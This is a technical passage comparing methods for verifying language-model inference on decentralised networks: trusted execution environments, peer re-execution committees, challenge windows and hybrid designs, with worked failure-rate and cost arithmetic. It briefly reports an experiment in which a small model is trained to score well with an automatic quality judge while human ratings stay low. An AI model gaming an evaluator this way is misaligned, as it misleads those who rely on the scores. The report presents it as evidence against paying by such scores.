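- A verifier needs 1.5 seconds to process the prompt and answer in one pass. On a busy server, each existing token costs a quarter as much computing as a new one, so the pass costs a third as much as the original inference.
- A vote takes one second, and there are no other network delays.

| Arrangement | First words readable | Whole answer readable | User can rely on it | Added computing |
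|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.5 s | 20.5 s | Never | None |
| TEE, well tuned | 1.7 s | 22.3 s | 22.3 s | 3% |
| TEE, badly tuned | 2.0 s | 32.7 s | 32.7 s | 54% |
| Three peers generate the answer before release | 23.5 s | 23.5 s | 23.5 s | 200% |
| Three verifiers check the answer before release | 23.0 s | 23.0 s | 23.0 s | 100% |
| Random audits of 1% of answers | 0.5 s | 20.5 s | No fixed time | 0.3% |
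| One-hour challenge window | 0.5 s | 20.5 s | About 1 hour | 33% if one watcher checks every answer |
| Seven-day challenge window | 0.5 s | 20.5 s | About 7 days | 33% if one watcher checks every answer |

The times in the "rely" column assume that the method itself works and, for the challenge window, that somebody has checked the answer.

Checking the answer before release barely delays the complete text, but the developer waits 23 seconds to see the first words instead of half a second. The network could avoid this wait by showing the text as it arrives and adding the verdict 2.5 seconds after it ends. The assumed one-second vote is optimistic for a network that records sealed votes on Ethereum, which adds a block every 12 seconds. Committing and revealing the votes in separate blocks would take roughly 12 to 24 seconds.

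A developer who doesn't want to wait for the window to close can pay a second host to check the answer and get the result within seconds. This doesn't help if a blockchain program releases money only after the window closes.

### Which uses can wait

A later correction is good enough when the user can redo the work. A company that has a model sort 100,000 customer reviews overnight can rerun the batch if an audit fails. Someone reading a draft or a meeting summary loses little if a warning arrives an hour later. Prediction market operators can often wait too, by holding the winnings until the window closes.

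Ribeiro Alves and colleagues say that verifiable inference is most valuable when an answer triggers an irreversible action or settles a dispute. A challenge window suits disputes much better than irreversible actions. A trading bot that waits an hour misses the price, but if it trades immediately, the network may still overturn the answer it acted on. If the network later slashes the provider, challengers and verifiers share part of the confiscated stake under EigenAI's rules, and the rest may be destroyed or go to a treasury. A customer who lost money but didn't bring the challenge has no claim to the stake.

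Let *q* be the chance that the answer is false and *L* the loss the user could not recover if it is. Acting before the answer is final makes sense only if the expected loss, *qL*, is less than the cost of waiting. With one false answer in 10,000 and a possible loss of $1 million, *qL* is $100. Waiting an hour may cost a trader more than that, but a company paying an ordinary invoice loses almost nothing by waiting.

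If a payment can be neither delayed nor reversed, the check has to finish before the payment is made. The options are an attested TEE, a committee that votes before release, or a zero-knowledge proof if the model is small enough. The TEE is the fastest in the example, but on its own it provides no way to correct an answer if someone later shows that the quote was forged. Chan and colleagues therefore treat a quote as only provisional finality. The same limits apply to a coding agent about to delete files or publish a password. It can wait 2.5 seconds for a verdict before running the command, but few developers would let it wait an hour.

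## Hardware, model weights and data each method needs

The developer needs no special hardware for either method, since a laptop can check an attestation quote or read a committee's verdict. Trusted hardware requires the provider to have a chip with a TEE. Peer verification requires verifiers to have enough memory to run the same model, and sometimes the same type of GPU as the provider. These requirements weaken an argument that supporters of peer verification often make, that trusted hardware ties users to a few makers' chips while peers can check answers on whatever machines they own.

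### The small enclaves of early SGX

The argument was largely right when SGX was new, because an enclave had at most 128 megabytes of protected memory and programs that needed more ran very slowly. VGG16, an image classifier, already took up about 550 megabytes.

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) avoids this by keeping only a small part of the work in the enclave. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which an ordinary GPU does far faster, so the enclave sends the multiplications to an untrusted GPU in the same machine and checks the results. The enclave runs the steps between the multiplications itself, because they are harder to check from outside and take only about 1.5% of VGG16's computing time on a CPU.

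The check is a randomised test that Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the enclave wants the product of these two matrices, where a semicolon starts a new row:

*A* = [1, 2; 3, 4] and *B* = [5, 6; 7, 8].

The GPU returns *C* = [19, 22; 43, 50]. The enclave draws a random vector, say *s* = (2, 3), and computes

*Bs* = (5·2 + 6·3, 7·2 + 8·3) = (28, 38),

*A*(*Bs*) = (1·28 + 2·38, 3·28 + 4·38) = (104, 236),

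*Cs* = (19·2 + 22·3, 43·2 + 50·3) = (104, 236).

The last two results match, so the enclave accepts *C*. If the GPU had returned 51 instead of 50, the second entry of *Cs* would be 239 and the enclave would reject *C*. The test would miss this error only if the second number in *s* were 0, which has a one-in-ten chance if the enclave draws from 0 to 9.

The chance of missing an error is at most 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of values each entry of the vector *s* can take. Repeating the test *k* times with fresh vectors lowers this limit to 1/*m*^*k*. Tramèr and Boneh used about a million values and ran the test twice per layer, so a host had less than one chance in 22 billion of getting the enclave to accept a false result in a 50-layer network.

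The enclave has to keep *s* secret. A host that knew *s* = (2, 3) could return 46 and 48 in the second row, and the total would still be 236.

For two *n*-by-*n* matrices, the test takes 3*n*² multiplications instead of *n*³. When *n* is 1,000, that is 3 million instead of a billion. For our two-by-two example, the test takes more multiplications than computing the product, 12 instead of 8. The model's weights stay the same from one input to the next, so the enclave can multiply them by *s* once and store the result. This cut the memory needed for VGG16 from 550 megabytes to 36.

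Across several image classifiers, Slalom was 6 to 20 times faster than running everything in the enclave, but an unprotected GPU was still at least 2.5 times faster than Slalom. The test also needs exact arithmetic, because rounding would make honestly computed products fail. Slalom therefore converts weights and inputs to whole numbers, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.5% on the networks tested, all far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

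Slalom can also hide the user's input from the GPU, though the GPU's owner still sees the weights. If a layer multiplies its input by 3 and the input is 5, the enclave adds a random 100 and sends 105. The GPU returns 315, and the enclave subtracts 300, which it computed beforehand, to get 15. Each random number can be used only once, and preparing it takes as much arithmetic as the layer itself, so this helps only if the enclave has idle time between requests.

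Slalom splits a model between a trusted chip and an untrusted one because Intel's trusted hardware limited how much memory it could use. Intel has since raised that limit, and GPU makers have added protection to their chips, so a provider no longer has to split the model.

### Which GPUs offer protection in 2026

NVIDIA supports confidential computing on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of GPU. *Supported Platforms*, a list for its protected-container software, includes the H100, the H200, the B200 and the server edition of the RTX Pro 6000. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, also from NVIDIA, lists the B300 as well. It advertises up to 98% of normal speed, although NVIDIA's own measurements show throughput losses of up to 7.5%.

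AMD now offers an alternative to NVIDIA. It launched the MI455X on 23 July 2026 and says the GPU supports a TEE. However, AMD designed it for racks of 72 GPUs, so it is unlikely to suit a small hosting firm.

Besides the GPU, NVIDIA's container software requires one of a few recent server processors from Intel or AMD. Every GPU in the machine must be in confidential mode and assigned to the same protected virtual machine, so a host with an eight-GPU server cannot run one GPU in confidential mode and rent out the other seven without it.

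Most GPUs that individuals own do not support confidential computing. The RTX 4090, a popular gaming card, belongs to a generation that NVIDIA does not list as supporting it. According to *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the DGX Spark desktop computer also lacks support, even though it has a Blackwell GPU. Peer verification can use a wider range of GPUs, since Ong and colleagues tested their TOPLOC fingerprints on RTX 4090s.

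### Processors, phones and Macs

A provider without a suitable GPU can run the model on a protected CPU, but much more slowly. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2025) compared small models in a TDX virtual machine with the same models on an unprotected GPU. The GPU was 7 to 22 times faster. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights produced 6.4 tokens per second under TDX and 117 on the GPU, so a 1,000-token answer would take about two and a half minutes instead of nine seconds.

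These ratios are only a rough guide, because in the same tests several small models ran more than twice as fast inside TDX as on the same processors without it. Encryption should not speed anything up, so the two set-ups probably differed in some way besides TDX, although Dong and colleagues attribute the speedup to how TDX handles the CPU.

Llama 3.1 405B would be much slower. Generating each token requires reading all 810 gigabytes of weights, and a server processor with eight channels of DDR5-4800 memory reads at most 307 gigabytes per second. Each token would take at least 2.6 seconds, and a 1,000-token answer about 44 minutes.

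Memory is the limiting factor on phones. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran language models inside Arm's TrustZone on a small development board with a phone-class chip. An 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, while phones have 24 at most. Permanently reserving that much for TrustZone would leave too little for other apps. Claiming it only when needed delays the first token by as much as 11.6 seconds, partly because TrustZone requires large unbroken stretches of memory and the phone has to move other data to free them.

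TZ-LLM shortens the wait by loading the weights in the order the model uses them, so computation can start before loading finishes. It also lets TrustZone temporarily use the phone's AI accelerator. With these changes, the first token came on average 5% to 28% later than without protection, depending on the model and task.

But TZ-LLM protects the model maker's weights from the phone's owner, which is a different problem from our developer's. It also does not defend against physical attacks on memory, which TrustZone leaves unencrypted. Even an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 17 times the memory of the largest phones.

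Macs can hold larger models because Apple's chips share one pool of memory between CPU and GPU. Darkbloom, the Eigen Labs project, sends prompts to Macs that their owners are not using. The largest model in its paper *Decentralized Private AI Inference* has 239 billion weights and needs a Mac with 256 gigabytes of memory.

A central coordinator in a protected virtual machine at Google decrypts each prompt to route and bill it, then encrypts it again for the chosen Mac. Apple's App Attest service certifies that the Mac holds a key belonging to Darkbloom's signed app. According to Darkbloom's *Trust levels*, the coordinator also checks every five minutes that two of the Mac's built-in protections are still on. The app blocks debuggers and prevents other programs from reading its memory.

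These measures do not establish which model produced an answer. Darkbloom warns that "attestation is not proof of computation correctness". It once promised that a Mac's owner "cannot read what you sent", but now says only that its checks reduce the risk. Users have to trust the coordinator's report of those checks because it does not publish Apple's raw certificates. Darkbloom lets more people become providers, but all providers need Apple chips, and new providers need macOS 27 or later.

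### What a verifier needs to repeat the work

A verifier that reruns the inference needs enough GPU memory to hold the model, but it doesn't need a TEE. The table gives the fewest GPUs that can hold the weights of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Format of the weights | Size | RTX 4090 (24 GB) | H100 (80 GB) | MI455X (432 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1,620 GB | 68 | 21 | 4 |
| 16-bit | 810 GB | 34 | 11 | 2 |
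| 8-bit | 405 GB | 17 | 6 | 1 |

The verifier also needs space for the cache. For every token, each of the model's 126 layers stores two lists of 8 × 128 numbers, at two bytes per number:

126 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.5 megabytes.

A 1,500-token exchange therefore adds less than a gigabyte, but a 128,000-token conversation adds about 66.

A verifier can't save memory by using an 8-bit copy of the model to check a 16-bit answer, because its results would differ from an honest provider's in the same way a cheating provider's would. A committee of seven therefore needs seven full copies, or about 5.7 terabytes in total.

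A verifier has to store all of a model's weights even if the model uses only some of them for each token, because different tokens use different weights. Qwen3.5-397B, the model in NVIDIA's benchmark, uses 17 billion weights per token, but storing the whole model takes about 397 gigabytes at one byte per weight.

Two techniques reduce the memory that any one GPU needs. VeriLLM splits the model into blocks of layers, so if Llama 3.1 405B were split into ten equal blocks, each verifier would hold 81 gigabytes. A verifier can also load one layer at a time, because checking a finished answer takes a single pass through the model. One layer takes about 6.4 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card. Reading the whole model from a disk at 5 gigabytes per second takes about 160 seconds, which is too slow for a vote before release but fast enough for a one-hour challenge window.

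These techniques assume the network accepts small numerical differences. Networks that compare results byte for byte have much stricter requirements, because different GPUs add numbers in different orders. In EigenAI, as Ribeiro Alves and colleagues describe it, each request specifies the GPU type, the driver version and a hash of the software package, and verifiers must match all three. The network also fixes the GPU's clock speed.

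EigenAI's verifiers also need trusted hardware, because they may decrypt a disputed prompt only inside a TEE. If the provider used an H100, a verifier needs an H100 in confidential mode. Peer verification here ties its participants to particular chips more tightly than trusted hardware does, since a host that relies on attestation alone could move from H100s to B200s and only have to update the list of configurations that users accept. RepOps works across different GPUs, but its published version would need a single GPU that can hold all the 32-bit weights, and none in the table has enough memory.

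### Who sees the weights and the prompt

To repeat a calculation, a verifier needs the weights, the settings, the full prompt and, if the provider sampled with a seed, the seed. The full prompt includes any hidden instructions the provider added and any documents or search results the model used. EigenAI lets a request include a hash that covers such documents, which stops anyone from swapping them later, but the verifier still has to obtain the documents.

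Peer checkers need a copy of the model's weights. Llama's weights are public, so a developer using Llama can easily meet this requirement. The requirement rules out ordinary peer checking of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI would have to give strangers the weights, its most valuable asset. A company could give the weights to a few auditors under contract, but users would then have to rely on auditors the company chose.

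| Method | Who can read the weights | Who can read the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Seven peers repeat every answer | The provider and all seven | The provider and all seven |
| Auditors repeat 1% of answers | The provider and the auditors | The provider; the auditors for 1% of prompts |
| Slalom with hidden inputs | The enclave and the host | The enclave |
| TEE with a protected GPU | The attested code | The attested code |
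| Darkbloom | The app on the Mac | The coordinator and the app on the Mac |

The entries for hardware assume that nobody has broken the protection and that the attested code doesn't leak.

Every additional party that sees a prompt could leak it. If each party has an independent 1% chance of leaking a prompt, adding seven verifiers to a single provider raises the chance of a leak from 1% to 7.7%. Random audits expose fewer prompts, but the customer can't choose which ones. A customer who sends 1,000 medical records to a network that audits 1% of answers should expect auditors to see about ten of them.

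Peers could use secure multi-party computation, which splits data among several machines so that none of them holds all of it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the essay by a Ritual employee, notes that this method adds delay and network traffic and reduces throughput, so it is a poor fit for machines spread around the world.

A TEE can hide both the prompt and a closed model's weights from the machine's operator. NVIDIA cites Dell and SpaceXAI as companies that use its technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' own premises. Users of a closed model gain less, because they have no official copy to check against the measured hash. The hash can show them that the file hasn't changed since last week, but they have to trust the model's owner about which model it contains.

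### Dependence on the chip maker

This secrecy requires trusting the company that made the chip. Gu and colleagues found that only one component of NVIDIA's system, the driver's kernel module, was open source. NVIDIA's patents and a presentation that the researchers consulted identify different processors inside the GPU as the source of the attestation report. Gu and colleagues say this discrepancy doesn't affect users, but it shows how little an outsider can confirm.

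The Ritual essay argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of every processor they sell. If so, a government could order the chip maker to hand over a machine's keys and the cloud company to intercept its traffic. The author admits that this is speculative, and both companies would have to cooperate.

Peers that rerun an open model depend less on chip makers. They still need NVIDIA or AMD to sell them GPUs, and a network that compares outputs byte for byte may have trouble replacing a GPU type that goes out of production. But they don't rely on a secret key in the chip, so someone who stole or demanded such a key couldn't use it to make a false answer pass a recomputation.

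## Designs that use both methods

Several networks use both TEEs and peer verification. The combination is harder to defeat than either check alone only if an attacker has to defeat both, and in many designs defeating one is enough.

### How two failure rates combine

Suppose a network runs our developer's Llama 3.1 405B in a TEE and also has a committee check each answer. Assume that the hardware check passes 2% of wrong answers, that the committee passes 3%, and that the two fail independently. If the network releases an answer only when both checks pass it, the share of wrong answers that get through is

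0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06%.

If one pass is enough, the share is

1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 4.94%,

which is worse than either check alone. A network's operators can end up with this weaker rule by accident, for instance if they accept the committee's verdict whenever attestation is down.

A network that requires both checks also withholds more honest answers. If the hardware check wrongly rejects 1% of them, perhaps because of expired certificates, and the committee wrongly rejects 2%, the network withholds 1 − (0.99 × 0.98) = 2.98%. If passing either check were enough, it would withhold 0.02%.

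The 0.06% depends on the two checks failing independently. Suppose instead that one cause defeats both checks for a fraction *s* of wrong answers, while their overall failure rates stay at 2% and 3%. If the remaining failures are independent, the share that passes both is

*s* + (0.02 − *s*)(0.03 − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

With *s* = 1%, that is 1.02%, or 17 times as much as before.

| Rule | Wrong answers accepted, independent failures | Wrong answers accepted, *s* = 1% | Wrong answers accepted, *s* = 2% |
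|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks must pass | 0.06% | 1.02% | 2% |
| One pass is enough | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3% |

One such common-mode failure would be a flaw in a chip that the provider and every verifier use. If the network counts any vote that comes with a valid quote, someone who can forge quotes can supply both the provider's attestation and the committee's votes, so the committee adds no protection, regardless of its size.

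The percentages are also averages over many providers. A provider with a stolen signing key passes the hardware check every time, so its customers can rely only on the committee, which misses 3% of wrong answers.

Virani (2026), in *AZR*, makes a similar point about a TEE backed by challengers who can dispute its answers. If three challengers are each online 99% of the time and their outages are independent, all three are absent once in a million cases. Multiplying that by the chance of a hardware break gives a tiny failure rate. But if the attacker who breaks the hardware also bribes or blocks the challengers, the combined failure rate is that of the hardware alone. Virani would use the lower figure only where the need for physical access makes such coordination implausible. That seems too generous, because an attacker who has put in the effort to extract a key has good reason to bribe or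 block the challengers too.

Blockchain systems that check ordinary transactions have already faced shared weaknesses. Taiko is a rollup, a network that processes transactions away from Ethereum and then proves the results to it. According to BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026), a thief took about $1.7 million from Taiko in June 2026. Someone had put the private key that Taiko used to sign its enclave software in a public code repository, and the program that checked quotes did not reject enclaves in debug mode, which leaves their memory open to the host. Two different enclave programs would share the second weakness if the same program checked both their quotes. Taiko's *proving system* describes a rule that requires two proofs, at least one of them a zero-knowledge proof, to avoid relying on enclaves alone.

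Zero-knowledge proofs can also share weaknesses. According to Abrams (2026) in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, the Ethereum Foundation warned on 6 December 2026 that today's computers could attack the cryptography behind Tornado Cash, a privacy service. The weakness is in BN254, an elliptic curve that various projects use for proofs. White notes in *Assume it's cooked* that the foundation explained neither the flaw nor the cost of exploiting it. A network that required two BN254-based proofs could lose both checks at once.

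### EigenAI

EigenAI protects integrity by having verifiers re-execute the inference, and it uses TEEs to keep prompts secret while they do so. Eigen Labs announced in the EigenCloud post *Deterministic Inference Is Here* that the service is "live on mainnet", meaning the main blockchain rather than a test network.

EigenAI's verifiers can compare answers byte for byte because its software fixes the order of the arithmetic. The software builds on llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models, and adds its own code for matrix multiplication. Each group of GPU threads always computes the same part of the result and combines its partial sums in the same pattern. The code avoids operations in which threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

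Ribeiro Alves and colleagues report 10,000 matching test runs on two H100 machines, using 1,000 prompts for summarising, reasoning and coding. In each run, they compared the model's scores as well as the tokens it chose. Outputs still matched when the team ran other work on the same GPUs or varied the batch size by 20%. A busy server's batches can vary much more than that, although the software is meant to give the same result at any batch size. Outputs from an A100 and an H100 never matched. The researchers promise figures for the cost of audits and challenges but report none.

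After answering a request, the provider signs a receipt that contains hashes of the request and the answer and identifies the model and the type of GPU. The provider encrypts the request and answer with EigenAI's public key and posts them with the receipt on EigenDA, a storage network meant to keep the record available and unchanged. The challenge window then opens.

A stranger who wants to dispute an answer sees only encrypted text and hashes, so they can't tell which answers look wrong and have to pick some blindly for verifiers to check. Our developer, as the user, is better placed because they have the prompt and could rent the same kind of GPU to repeat the run.

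In a full challenge, the network draws a stake-weighted committee. Each member then:

1. starts a TEE with the approved software and obtains a quote;
2. presents the quote to a group of key holders, each of which has one share of EigenAI's private key;
3. rebuilds the key inside the TEE and decrypts the request and answer;
4. runs the model again and votes on whether the bytes match.

In the paper's example, the provider keeps its stake only if at least two-thirds of the votes are for a match. Otherwise, the network slashes the stake and replaces the answer with the committee's majority output. Attackers can therefore get an honest provider slashed with just over a third of the votes. Suppose the network draws 21 equal seats in proportion to stake, and attackers hold 30% of the stake. They have about a 28% chance of getting at least the eight seats they need. With exactly eight, the 13 honest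 members would still be the majority, so the provider would lose its stake and the network would replace its answer with an identical one.

To get a false answer upheld, the same attackers would need 14 seats, which they get less than 0.1% of the time. One passage in the paper suggests that the committee represents most of the network's stake. That would reduce the danger to honest providers, because attackers with 30% of the stake would usually fall short of a third. But verifiers with most of the stake would then have to rerun the answer in every dispute, and another passage says a small committee is enough.

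Splitting the decryption key protects it in storage, but every committee member rebuilds the whole key, so someone who extracts it from one TEE, or obtains it with a forged quote, can decrypt everything that providers published under it. If the network handles 100,000 requests a day and changes its key every 30 days, one leak exposes up to three million exchanges, even if the dispute concerned only one. Changing the key later doesn't protect those exchanges, because the thief can keep both the old key and the published records. A safer design would have each key holder partly decrypt only the disputed record, so that nobody rebuilds the key.

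EigenAI also lets a provider that works outside a TEE read the prompt before any dispute begins. Ribeiro Alves and colleagues list the provider among the parties that never see readable text, but in their procedure the provider runs the model on the request and encrypts the record afterwards. The receipt can include a quote from a TEE, but doesn't have to.

A single broken TEE threatens integrity much less than confidentiality. Its owner could vote without running the model, but a dishonest verifier could cast a false vote anyway. The stolen key can decrypt records but can't sign a provider's receipts. To falsify an answer, an attacker therefore has to avoid re-execution or outvote the verifiers, while reading prompts takes only one broken TEE. Because re-execution protects integrity and the TEE protects confidentiality, multiplying their failure rates doesn't give the failure rate of the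 combined design.

A software flaw could be worse than a broken chip, because all the verifiers run the same approved package. If a malicious request exploited a bug in that package, every committee member who reran the request would be exposed. The attacker might then control the votes and take the key from TEEs whose hardware was working correctly.

A related design, AFTUNE, checks sampled parts of a computation inside a TEE. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) says AFTUNE audits proprietary models, whose owners wouldn't give the weights to ordinary peers. If only one TEE does the checking, a cheater can succeed if the sample misses the cheating or if they break the TEE.

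### Optimistic TEE-Rollups

Optimistic TEE-Rollups (OTR), a design by Chan and colleagues at DGrid AI, applies the two checks in sequence. The user encrypts a prompt for an enclave, which runs the model and produces a quote covering hashes of the prompt and the answer. If the quote is valid, the user can accept the answer provisionally. The answer becomes final when a challenge window closes or a zero-knowledge proof confirms it.

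An attacker only has to defeat the TEE to fool users who act on the provisional answer, since the second check protects those who wait for it. Base's *Proof System* describes a similar sequence for ordinary transactions on Base, another Ethereum rollup, where a TEE usually supplies the first proof and a zero-knowledge proof can later support or dispute it.

During OTR's window, challengers can rerun the model with settings that make results identical to the last bit. If a challenger gets a different answer, the two sides narrow the dispute to one layer and then to one matrix multiplication. A trusted verifier or a program on the blockchain then repeats that multiplication. Chan and colleagues argue that this protects users even if a provider has stolen a signing key, because one honest challenger would expose a false answer.

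But the challenger needs the prompt, and OTR's published record contains only the prompt's hash. For a private prompt, the user may be the only outsider who can check the answer. OTR avoids EigenAI's shared decryption key but excludes most potential challengers. The record also includes the answer, apparently in readable form, which may reveal much of the prompt.

Random spot checks are meant to catch cheating that nobody challenges. In the paper's security analysis, each answer has a chance *ρ* of needing a zero-knowledge proof, with a suggested value of about 1%. The algorithm instead selects a whole batch with probability *ρ* and checks one answer in it, so each answer in a batch of *n* has only a *ρ*/*n* chance of being checked, or one in 10,000 for a batch of 100. If nobody challenges answers, deterring a provider from falsifying a single answer in a batch of that size would take 100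 times the stake that the analysis implies.

The published cost of $0.07 per query appears to match the weaker version. Chan and colleagues put the cost of verifying a proof at $45. Checking 1% of answers would add 45 cents to the average cost per query, bringing it to 52 cents. Checking one in 10,000 would add less than half a cent.

Their delay figures have the same problem. They say that a proof for a 7-billion-weight model takes more than 1,200 seconds. Proving 1% of answers would therefore add over 12 seconds to the average time to finality, but they report an average of 0.8 seconds. *Sable*'s newer prover takes roughly 20 seconds for a thousand tokens on a larger model, which would cut the added time to about 0.2 seconds.

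Chan and colleagues produced all of OTR's speed results by simulating H100s rather than testing real protected GPUs, and they based the TEE slowdown on NVIDIA's theoretical figures. They estimated blockchain fees on a simulated copy of Ethereum. They also claim that OTR reaches 99% of the throughput of a centralised service, which conflicts with their assumption that a TEE makes inference take 15% longer. With that slowdown, a server running at full capacity would reach at most 87%.

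In another experiment, which compared answers rather than speed, Chan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama to score well with an automatic judge of answer quality. Over 1,000 queries, it scored 0.89, almost the same as the honest 70-billion-weight model's 0.91. Human ratings were 0.52 for the smaller model and 0.88 for the larger one. This is good evidence against paying providers according to an automatic quality score. It doesn't test OTR's own protection, which relies on the measurement to identify the right model, and the measurement can do that only if it also covers the weights.

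AZR, Virani's design, chooses the checks separately for each request. It calculates a risk score

*R* = *αV* + *βA* + *γD*,

where *V* reflects the money at risk, *A* how exposed the provider is to attack and *D* the sensitivity of the data. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* add up to 1. Low-risk requests get only a TEE, medium-risk ones also allow disputes, and high-risk ones require a zero-knowledge proof as well. After the discovery of a hardware flaw, the network can lower the threshold for the extra checks.

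This makes sense for the financial risk but is less suitable for private data. A higher *D* can move a medical record from the TEE-only level to one where challengers need the record to recompute the answer. Virani's performance figures are also partly projections from other systems, especially for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA.

### Atoma

*Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (Lee, António and Khan, 2024) describes a simpler design, the Atoma network, which uses a method called Sampling Consensus to check answers and TEEs to protect privacy. Users who ask for privacy get a node with a TEE. The paper leaves it to future work to strengthen the integrity check with attestation. An attacker therefore only has to defeat the sampling to falsify an answer, or the TEE to read a prompt.

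The paper, written for Atoma, describes leaks through memory access patterns as unlikely, because a model's matrix operations access memory in much the same way whatever the input. TDXRay later recovered prompts from the tokenizer's memory accesses, which happen before those operations.

Lee and colleagues also suggest encrypting a prompt twice, once for an Intel TEE and once for an AMD TEE, so that an attacker would have to break both to read it. This protects the prompt on its way to the model. But the model needs unencrypted text, so one machine has to remove the last layer of encryption. If the AMD machine does this and runs the model, an attacker can read the prompt by breaking that machine alone.

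### Why more operators help integrity and hurt secrecy

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the essay by a Ritual employee, argues that having more operators run the same request makes wrong outputs easier to detect, because one honest operator can notice that the outputs differ and raise an alarm. It also argues that sharing a secret among more operators makes it harder to protect, because any one of them can leak it.

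Suppose each operator independently has a 20% chance of being dishonest about results and a 1% chance of leaking the prompt.

| Operators running the request | All dishonest | Dishonest majority | At least one dishonest | At least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% | 48.8% | 3.0% |
| 7 | 0.001% | 3.3% | 79.0% | 6.8% |
| 21 | Almost zero | 0.1% | 99.1% | 19.0% |

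The calculation supports the argument about detection, but, as with VeriLLM, a vote still has to uphold an objection. With 21 operators, at least one is almost always dishonest and could object to a true answer. If a majority decides, the relevant figures are in the dishonest-majority column, where integrity improves far more slowly.

The operators also have to be independent. The essay points out that a network can be open to anyone and still run every node on Google's machines in the United States. Adding operators in other countries makes it harder for one company or government to falsify every result, but it weakens secrecy because another government could force an operator to hand over the same prompt.

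A network can, however, add operators without giving each one a copy of every secret. If each node has a 1% chance of leaking and a network of 1,000 nodes sends each prompt to only one, the chance that a particular prompt leaks is still 1%. When a secret is split into shares, adding holders can even make it safer. If seven holders each have one share of a key and rebuilding it takes four, the chance that enough shares leak is about three in ten million at the same leak rate. EigenAI has this protection while its key is in storage, but loses it in a dispute, when each committee member rebuilds the whole key.
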